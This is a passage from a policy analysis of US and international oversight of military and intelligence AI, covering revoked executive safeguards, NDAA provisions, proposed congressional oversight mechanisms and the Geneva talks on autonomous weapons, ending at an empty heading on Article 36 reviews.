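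In 2024, EFF criticised Biden's memorandum for encouraging agencies to use private AI. People already struggle to learn when a company's software has made a decision about them, or to appeal against it. EFF argued that secrecy would make this worse, and noted that it had gone to court several times to obtain even basic rules on government surveillance. The criticism applies at least as well to NSPM-11, which also encourages agencies to use private AI but requires them to publish less.

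### How easily a president can revoke the rules

Trump ended the framework with one sentence, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". He did not need a vote or public consultation. Nobody could have enforced the old safeguards in court, because Biden's memorandum, like Trump's, expressly creates no rights against the government.

The change was more abrupt because the revocation took effect immediately, while the replacement policy was due three months later and still isn't public after six. Trump could have kept the old safeguards until the new ones were ready. Some agencies may have kept their own versions of the old safeguards, but it is unclear which of those count as "associated guidance".

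Rules that are this easy to change have a reasonable defence. AI moves quickly, and a safeguard written for the models of 2024 may not suit those of 2026. Biden also issued his rules without a vote, shortly before an election that his party lost, so a new president has a good claim to revise them. A future president could restore the framework just as quickly. This defence works well for technical details such as testing methods, but less well for limits on what the executive may do to people, because a president is most likely to want those limits removed when they block something the president wants to do.

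The loss of a presidential rule can also weaken the rules below it. A revised Department of Homeland Security directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the department's AI chief waive any of the directive's requirements, even prohibitions. The directive covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which for national security systems included Biden's nine prohibitions until June. The AI chief could not have waived those prohibitions.

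Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that such a waiver involves no independent privacy review or notice to Congress and has no expiry date. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* also reports that in September the department's immigration agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency said it would assess any AI used under the contract against the directive.

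Intelligence officials tried to make some of their own rules more durable. In August 2024 John Beieler, who oversaw a council of the spy agencies' AI chiefs, told The Washington Times (2024) that the practices in a coming directive were good "regardless of" the political landscape. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* is dated 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The directive tasks the intelligence agencies' joint AI chief with speeding up responsible adoption, in coordination with a civil liberties officer. It isn't clear whether NSPM-11 displaced the directive, and a later intelligence director could rewrite it.

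A statute is harder to remove than a presidential memorandum because a president can't revoke it alone. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3334m, reproduced on congress.wiki, the Director of National Intelligence must have policies on the intelligence agencies' use of AI and review them every year, and officials must set testing standards. But the director, whom the president appoints, decides much of what the policies contain.

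## What the US Congress has required, and proposals for stronger oversight

Congress has passed few laws on AI. Most of those enacted since late 2022 were part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The NDAA sets policy and approves spending levels for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It passes almost every year, so members attach measures that might fail on their own.

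The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many of them push agencies to adopt AI faster. These are the main ones that supervise or restrict its use:

| Section | What Congress requires | What it leaves to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 6602 | Each intelligence agency has a chief AI officer, and its head evaluates how its AI performs | The measures, the pass mark, and the response to a bad result |
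| 6603 | The intelligence agencies' joint AI chief sets testing standards in proportion to risk | The content of the standards and the date |
| 1535 | A Pentagon steering committee reports on artificial general intelligence by 31 January 2027 | Staff, budget and effort |
| 1533 | A Pentagon team writes a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, and the Pentagon assesses its major systems by January 2028 | How well a model must perform, and how to treat systems with fewer than 500 users |
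| 1061 | The Pentagon notifies the defence committees within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons | When to grant a waiver, and for how long |
| 1654 | Only troops or federal employees decide to fire missile defences, and the Pentagon may not rent such defences by subscription | Other kinds of outsourcing |

### The intelligence agencies

Section 6602, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), lists eight qualities that agency heads must evaluate: efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. It defines none of them and doesn't require agencies to send their evaluations to Congress. An agency could plausibly claim to have complied by writing a paragraph about each quality once a year.

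The section also requires an intelligence official to draft model contract terms on data rights and on avoiding dependence on one supplier's software. Agencies must consider these terms but don't have to use them. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) argues that they could still help, because an agency with better rights to its data and software can more easily leave a supplier that performs badly.

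Section 6603 applies the agencies' AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to public models they install on classified networks. The testing standards must cover common tasks such as translation and recognising objects. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, these provisions do not authorise officials to make a supplier alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". The archive's summary overstates this as a prohibition, since an official could still claim the power under another law.

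Toh calls the two sections "threadbare" beside Biden's 2024 framework, but Trump has since revoked the framework, and the two sections are still law.

The firmest AI rule for US intelligence agencies is section 6604 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which bans the Chinese model DeepSeek from their systems. The act lists the amounts it authorises for intelligence in a classified schedule.

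### The steering committee and the model assessments

The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are supposed to lead the AI Futures Steering Committee. Its report must include a policy for evaluating and governing systems that approach artificial general intelligence, a forecast of how rivals will develop theirs, and safeguards to ensure that people still make the important decisions.

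Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or money and requires it to meet only once every three months. It might therefore meet three or four times before the report is due. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. By the end of June no public document showed that it had done so, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans, and Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the work moving.

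The assessments under section 1533 are more likely to affect systems that soldiers already use, but the Pentagon doesn't have to assess its first major system until January 2028, and developers will have released many new models by then. The threshold of 500 users is also a poor guide to risk, because it would cover GenAI.mil, where people draft memos, but could miss a classified targeting tool with 40 users.

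### Missile defence and weapons waivers

Section 1654 followed reports that SpaceX and other companies wanted to own parts of the Golden Dome missile shield and charge the Pentagon a subscription. A company that owned the interceptors could raise the price or withhold the service. But Toh notes that the Pentagon already licenses the Maven Smart System from Palantir, and the act does not restrict such licensing of surveillance or targeting software.

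Section 1061 adds to two earlier requirements. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so their members should learn about the overdue update even if the public doesn't. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and fielded. The waiver notices must be unclassified, so a committee could publish them, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. None of these requirements lets Congress block a waiver.

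### The 2027 act and the separate bills

As of 5 December 2026, Congress has not passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A motion to begin debate on it failed in July, when Democrats objected to the total spending and the war with Iran. The House passed its bill on 22 July, mostly along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

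Staff have been negotiating a compromise since September. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took a first step towards combining the act with a bill to fund the government beyond 11 December, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, has said he is unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

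The Senate committee's bill has the more detailed rules on autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would write the directive's senior review into law and keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill doesn't mention the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether they would survive. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

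The House bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which must include procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. The bill would also set up a programme to report and track AI incidents.

The Senate committee's bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though AI could still advise the people who decide. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also proposed bills. Liang reports that the Democratic senators' other proposals protect Americans from domestic surveillance more specifically than the committee's text does.

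None of the separate bills appears to have become law. Any that Congress doesn't enact before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills would have better prospects in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, and Jack Reed, whose bill with Chris Coons supplied most of the Senate committee's language, is in line to lead that committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

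In the pair of assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen urges Congress to write the revised weapons directive into law once the Pentagon issues it, codify the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and fund independent evaluation. If Congress waits for the Pentagon's text and then enacts it unchanged, the Pentagon will have written the law that binds it.

### A framework statute for high-risk AI

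In Just Security, Deeks proposes a more ambitious law, a framework statute modeled on the law on covert action. Such a statute sets a procedure for a whole class of decisions and leaves each decision to officials.

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which the government means to hide its role. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3093, it works like this:

1. The president signs a written "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, officials make a written record of the president's decision at once, and the finding must follow within 48 hours.
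2. The finding names each agency that will take part. It can't approve an operation that has already happened or one that would break the Constitution or a statute.
3. The president reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.
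4. The president also reports significant changes to the operation.

The committees have no veto, but they can question officials, object in private and try to cut off funding. Congress tightened these rules in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair. President Reagan had signed one finding after the CIA had already helped ship arms to Iran, and he kept another from Congress for most of 1986.

### How the statute might apply to one system

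Suppose Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, wants software that detects an attack on American military networks, traces it to a machine abroad and disables that machine within seconds. The software would act without a person approving each counterattack. Directive 3000.09 exempts autonomous cyber tools, so the software would not need the senior review for autonomous weapons.

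A framework statute could deal with it in five steps:

1. **Trigger.** The statute covers any software that can damage foreign computers without a person approving each action. What the software can do decides whether it counts, whatever name the agency gives it.
2. **Finding.** The president explains in writing why waiting for human approval would defeat the purpose. The finding lists the networks that the software may defend, the countries where it may act, and the machines that it must avoid, such as those in hospitals.
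3. **Record.** Officials attach the test results. If the software picks the wrong machine once in 200 attempts and responds to 2,000 attacks a month, it will disable about ten innocent machines a month. The president signs with that number on the page.
4. **Notice.** The armed services and intelligence committees receive the finding and the record before the software goes into service. Their staff can question the testers.
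5. **Changes.** A new underlying model or a new region requires fresh notice, while a routine security patch does not. The finding also expires after two years, a limit that the covert action law lacks.

The law already requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. But with this software, the first notice could arrive after the machines had exchanged several rounds of attacks. If the Pentagon had to notify Congress about the software itself, members would learn of it while they could still object.

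The finding also makes the president responsible before anything goes wrong. A president who has signed a finding that accepts ten wrong machines a month can't easily blame the contractor for an eleventh. In Miller Center, Deeks gives the example of Volvo, which accepts responsibility in advance for accidents that its self-driving cars cause.

Defining what the statute covers is hard. If it covers too much, the president will sign hundreds of findings without reading them, so Congress might reserve the president's signature for the gravest uses and let agency heads sign for the rest. If it covers too little, agencies will describe their systems so that they fall outside it. The covert action law exempts "traditional military activities", and officials have argued for decades about which activities qualify.

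### Reports, a joint committee and an internal review

If Congress can't agree on a framework, Deeks would at least require regular reports on national security AI. Precedents include the report a president owes Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and the annual reports on foreign intelligence surveillance. A report only helps if the agency sends it and someone reads it. A petty measure in the Senate's 2027 bill might well get agencies to send them. It restricts some Pentagon officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

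Deeks also suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with permanent staff and a subcommittee for national security. Congress had a similar committee from 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

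The committee did its best work by inspecting sites in person. In late 1960 several members visited NATO air bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found allied aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs, in some places with little more than a single American sentry to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces had known about this arrangement and tolerated it. The members' report helped persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for such weapons in 1962.

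The same committee was a much weaker check on civilian nuclear power. Many of its members had spent years promoting reactors, and critics complained that it protected the industry from awkward questions about safety. Congress abolished it in 1977. Members of a joint AI committee would probably also be tempted to protect the industry, because data centres and defence contracts bring jobs to their districts. Limiting how long members may serve on it and keeping it out of decisions about AI spending would help.

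The third proposal is a standing review of high-risk AI tools by officials from several agencies. Deeks would model it on the procedures that Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. Such a review can start quickly because Congress does not have to vote on it, and State Department officials may notice a diplomatic risk that the Pentagon has missed. But later presidents can change it. Obama set his procedure by presidential policy in 2013, Trump loosened it in 2017, and Biden tightened it again in 2022. A statute could require the review and leave the details to each president.

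### What the public can debate

Secrecy about a particular system doesn't rule out public debate about the rules for systems of that type. At least four things can be public:

- **Categories of use.** Biden's framework published its list of prohibited uses without identifying any secret system. Congress could debate a similar list.
- **Error standards.** A law could require that at least one in ten people whom software flags for surveillance turn out to be a real threat. In the earlier invented case, the figure was below one in a hundred, so the agency would have had to improve the tool or drop it. A standard for false alarms tells an enemy very little. Publishing how often the tool misses real threats would be riskier.
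- **Totals.** Since 2014 the Director of National Intelligence has published yearly figures on surveillance. They show that the number of foreigners targeted under one large programme rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 246,000 in 2022, without naming any of them.
- **Unclassified counterparts.** Few outsiders know which face-recognition tools spies use, but anyone can study those at airports. Deeks argues that public opinion about civilian products influences what companies such as Google and OpenAI build, and so what security agencies can buy.

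The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, shows that such debate is possible but may need outside pressure. The 15-member commission, chaired by Eric Schmidt, met in private until EPIC sued and a federal judge ruled that it had to follow the laws on open records and open meetings. It then held public sessions. Its final report, published in March 2021, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but urged the government to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission's membership was not well balanced, since several commissioners worked for companies that sold technology to the government.

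The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024, but six months later it could no longer do its main work.

### Earlier attempts to oversee secret agencies

The largest open inquiry followed newspaper reports in late 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans. A Senate committee under Frank Church spent 1975 and early 1976 investigating the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. It found plots to assassinate foreign leaders, illegal opening of mail, and an NSA programme that had collected Americans' telegrams for decades. President Ford asked the committee to keep its assassination report secret, but the committee published it.

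The inquiry led to permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and, in 1978, to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve certain surveillance in secret. Those institutions have lasted almost fifty years, which is a good argument for statutes. But the inquiry began with a leak, long after much of the abuse had started.

The surveillance court has had a mixed record. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Officials often revise or withdraw weak applications, so the low rejection rate is limited evidence of lax review. Stronger evidence emerged in 2009, when the Justice Department informed the court that the NSA had spent more than two years checking newly collected phone records against a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the required legal standard. The judges had relied on the NSA's description of the system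 because they had no other. The NSA later admitted that no single person had understood the whole system, even though it did not use modern AI.

After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked details of the agency's surveillance, Congress let the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hear from independent lawyers and technical experts in important cases. It also required the government to release public versions of major rulings. An AI statute could adopt both measures. For example, it could appoint an expert with a security clearance to challenge an agency's test results, which would make it much harder for the agency to pad its written record.

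The privacy board was closer to that kind of critic. Its members had clearances, and in 2014 it reported publicly that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three to make formal decisions. A judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Congress had created the board by statute and given its members fixed terms, so establishing an overseer by law offers limited protection if the president can dismiss its members.

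### Leaks, delay and expertise

Telling more people about a secret programme does make leaks more likely, as agencies often object, but the largest leaks of recent decades came from people whom the executive branch had cleared, such as Snowden and the soldier Chelsea Manning. Adding a few dozen committee members and staff to the thousands who already know about a major programme raises the risk only slightly. The increase is greater for a programme that only twenty people know about, and in such cases notifying only eight congressional leaders may be a reasonable compromise.

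That compromise makes the lack of expertise worse. When the White House briefed a few members about warrantless wiretapping in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't consult staff. A neural network would be even harder for him to evaluate. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding the office in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year. Permanent staff with clearances are probably the most useful part of Deeks's proposed joint committee, and Congress could hire them without creating the committee.

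The objection that oversight causes delay is weaker against a requirement to notify Congress than against a requirement to get its approval. The covert action law doesn't make an agency wait for Congress to agree, and in an emergency it lets an operation start before the president's finding is in writing. Most of the time added by a notice requirement would go to testing the software and recording the results, so an agency that has already tested its tool would lose perhaps a few days.

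### Who may tell Congress

Any of these bodies would depend on people inside the programmes to report problems. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees and contractors' staff report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Later laws protect people who make these reports from retaliation.

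The definition of an urgent concern covers serious abuses and violations of law, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An analyst who thinks that a model flags too many innocent people may not know whether that complaint qualifies. A published error standard would help, because the analyst could report a tool that broke it as a violation. The channel can also fail for other reasons. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine for weeks, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

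Companies are the other main source of information, but Trump's November order requires tens of thousands of federal contractors and subcontractors to check with the White House before responding to requests from Congress. Those that disobey could lose their contracts and future federal work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Agencies must also get White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. The White House says it is protecting its confidential deliberations from harassment by Congress. Some of this confidentiality is legitimate, but a model's test results are mostly engineering data and reveal little about advice to a president. From January, committees under new leadership will be able to subpoena those results, and courts may have to decide how much the companies can withhold.

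## Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

An act of Congress binds only the United States, and opponents of such laws argue that rivals would carry on regardless. An international agreement could limit several armies. Governments have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss one for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft it, but they haven't decided whether it should be legally binding.

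### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention is a framework whose rules are in protocols that states have added over time. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the protocols' subjects. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for autonomous weapons, because states banned the lasers before armies had deployed them widely. The newest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003.

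The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new rule, as Khaama Press notes in a summary of Reuters' reporting. Procedure can also hinder the talks. In 2025 the parties skipped the general debate at their annual meeting, which ended after 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

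### From guiding principles to agreed elements

The parties agreed to take up the subject in 2013 and adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the main points are that international law takes priority over any weapon system and that people must remain responsible for its use at all times. News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported that Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the 2021 review conference, and that the parties only let their expert group continue its work.

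In 2023 they gave the group the more concrete task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what sort of instrument, according to a report by the UN (2025). The elements are draft provisions that could become part of a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and the group adopted the elements on 4 September 2026.

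For the first time, the group agreed on a description of the weapons it was discussing. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Shortly before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch put an interpretation of this description on record, according to a UN transcript. It applies to any system with these capabilities, regardless of what the designers intended. A ship's gun with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to qualify even if the crew normally fires it by hand. A weapon falls outside the description if people have chosen the particular formation it will attack, but not if they have chosen only a class of targets and left the system to select among them. The hypothetical drone that hunts for one model of radar would therefore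 count as autonomous under the group's description, as it does under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

The elements also affirm that states need control and human judgement to comply with the law of armed conflict, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They include measures to reduce bias and other risks throughout a weapon's life.

Agreement came at a price. At a preparatory meeting the following week, which the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes, several delegations listed what the group had cut:

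- requirements that weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable
- legal reviews after someone modifies a weapon
- human authorisation for significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets
- a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit
- references to ethics

Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The cuts matter because a predictability requirement gives testers something to measure. Much of the remaining text restates existing law.

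### The two tiers

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

- **Prohibited:** systems that people can't use under meaningful human control, such as those with unpredictable effects, and systems that target people.
- **Regulated:** all other autonomous weapons, with limits on matters such as the type of target, the area and the length of the mission.

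In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the guardian of the law of armed conflict, recommended a version of this. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and confine the others to "military objectives by nature", which are objects such as tanks that are always military, unlike a school that soldiers are using. The radar-hunting drone would fall into the regulated tier, so a treaty might limit the hundred square kilometres it could search or the hours it could spend searching. The treaty would ban the same drone if its software looked for men with rifles, however accurate it was.

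*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues against such bans because the rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants limits where and how an army may use autonomous weapons, but can't support a blanket prohibition. That is persuasive for some settings, such as a trench far from any civilians, where a weapon that attacks soldiers might distinguish well enough. But the law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Because a soldier's status can change in the seconds before impact and a radar's rarely does, there is good reason to treat weapons that target people more strictly.

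### What "meaningful human control" means

States have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. Campaigners generally use the term to mean that the people who launch a weapon understand how it will behave, know enough about the place where it will operate, and can limit or stop the attack. Pressing a button without knowing what will follow does not qualify. The term does not specify how much knowledge is enough, or whether setting limits an hour before the attack counts as control.

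In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object that the term has no measurable criteria for fast-moving or dispersed operations. They criticise the Pentagon's "appropriate" human judgement for largely the same reason.

The law professor Aurel Sari (2026) argues that the existing duty to verify targets applies to the actual person or object that the weapon selects. If so, after a commander approves a class of targets in advance, the weapon or its operator must still establish that the particular person or object belongs to that class.

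In 2025 delegations were arguing over "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later the phrase had become "control and human judgment". This is the main formula that the experts adopted, and it omits the word "meaningful". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy described this control as direct or indirect. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant control of a weapon. Everyone could accept the formula partly because an army that programmes a weapon carefully and then leaves it alone can claim to meet it.

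### The case for negotiating now

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the elements. They included 66 of the convention's 128 parties. About 100 countries want binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

Seven states formally proposed treaty negotiations before the November conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The UN transcript records several of their reasons. Austria feared that without common rules, countries would interpret the law differently. New Zealand wanted lasting shared obligations. Mexico argued that the disputes over the elements had already shown which matters need rules, so another round of discussion would add little. Panama said that if the experts were only going to repeat themselves, they should meet for no more than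 five days.

The Red Cross wants a new protocol mainly because it considers some of these weapons unpredictable. The person who launches one may not know what it will hit, or when. The Red Cross also told delegates that they should resolve disagreement over the missing bans in negotiations, rather than postpone negotiations because of it.

### The case against binding rules

Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions. It also says that the weapons can reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Russia is right that existing law applies, but if each state decides for itself what control means, no state can show that another has too little.

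The United States has long preferred a non-binding text. In 2021 its delegation said such a text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour. In September 2026 it praised the elements and asked for a multi-year mandate, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. It wanted more work on how the law applies and on when states should review a modified weapon. Those are real gaps, but the American position would let the experts fill them without creating an obligation.

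Israel also opposes a binding treaty in the near term. In September it called the convention the best place for the subject and stressed that the elements leave open the form of any agreement, but gave little further explanation.

India wants the experts to keep discussing the issue under the convention. It worries that new rules could stigmatise a technology and hinder legitimate research, and it points out that states face different security threats. It also wants to avoid a parallel set of rules.

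China is harder to classify. It supports developing rules for new technology by consensus, and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a report from The Guardian, lists it among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. This position may commit China to little, because its 2018 paper described the weapons of concern as ones that nobody can switch off once they have started and that learn to exceed human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise such thresholds for excluding most existing and near-term systems.

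Singapore made the best argument for patience. It shares the goal of binding rules but told the September meeting that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

### The November conference

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedural rules, diplomats told InfoCom. On the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of states that aren't parties, Antena 3 reports. Delegates then argued through the night over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

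Countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be a binding protocol, according to A News. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had sought a compromise.

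Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The choice of verb in the Geneva group's new mandate matters less than the headlines suggest. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later states adopted a binding treaty. But that committee knew it was writing a convention and could vote if consensus failed. The Geneva experts don't know what form their instrument will take, and they can't resort to a vote. The new mandate still goes further than the last one, because the group must now draft an instrument instead of elements for one. But any party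 can still block the text, or accept it only as voluntary guidance.

The conference also did not get to reviewing how well states obey the convention's existing protocols. This disappointed Nakamitsu, given the number of civilians dying in current wars.

### What 163 states asked for

A month before the conference, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Red Cross cited the resolution in its response to the Geneva outcome. The committee decides by majority vote, so neither Russia nor the United States can block a resolution there. But General Assembly resolutions on this subject aren't binding, and a government can vote for negotiations without committing itself to the outcome. That probably explains some of the gap between the 163 votes and the roughly 100 countries that want binding rules soon.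 The bodies in Geneva and New York also have different members, since all 193 UN states can vote in New York.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all joined the consensus on the elements in the Geneva text, so a diplomat can now hold any of them to the statement that accountability cannot pass to a machine. A majority vote could not have achieved this. But the consensus rule also let the most reluctant governments block any paragraph they did not accept.

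### A treaty outside the convention

States dissatisfied with progress under the convention have twice negotiated weapons bans outside it. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines without banning them, and a group of governments led by Canada negotiated a ban that states signed the following year. After the convention's 2006 review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, Norway started a separate process that led to a ban in 2008. The largest military powers stayed out of both treaties.

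The bans still changed behavior in some countries that had not joined them. The number of countries making anti-personnel mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. Although the United States had not joined the treaty banning cluster bombs, Textron, their last American maker, stopped producing them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. A ban can therefore affect suppliers in countries that reject it by influencing foreign customers and investors.

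These effects have weakened under military pressure. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. Few people would now describe both weapons as practically outlawed worldwide, as A News did in 2021.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Mines are recognisable and go on killing and injuring people for decades, while a drone may have chosen its own target because of a software setting that leaves no trace in the wreckage. Large armies also expect more from autonomy than they did from mines. In 2021, some diplomats warned that a ban among states without such weapons would achieve little. They were too pessimistic about how much it could pressure companies, but probably right that it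 would have little effect on Russia and the United States.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could take a middle course by spending the next two years writing a strong draft in Geneva, then taking it to the General Assembly in New York if someone blocks it. This would keep the major powers in the talks and give them a reason to compromise. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, followed a similar path. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote within days. China abstained but joined in 2020. South Africa, South Korea and India oppose moving the subject out of Geneva because they think separate forums would produce conflicting rules.

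### How far a treaty would reach development

The landmine treaty bans developing and producing mines as well as using them. The protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deal mainly with use, and sometimes with transfer. The one on blinding lasers, for example, forbids using and transferring them but doesn't mention development.

A ban on developing prohibited autonomous weapons would be hard to apply at the research stage, because the same image-recognition work can be used to detect people in both driverless cars and armed drones. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the elements limits legitimate research or requires states to share source code or training data. A treaty could work better if it applied when an army orders a weapon. If the rules required a time limit and a way to call off an attack, the contractor would have to build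 both into the weapon.

Treaties bind states, which must then pass laws to regulate their companies. Even a treaty that covered development would mostly affect firms that build weapons or adapt AI for them, and would have little effect on the training of general-purpose models.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

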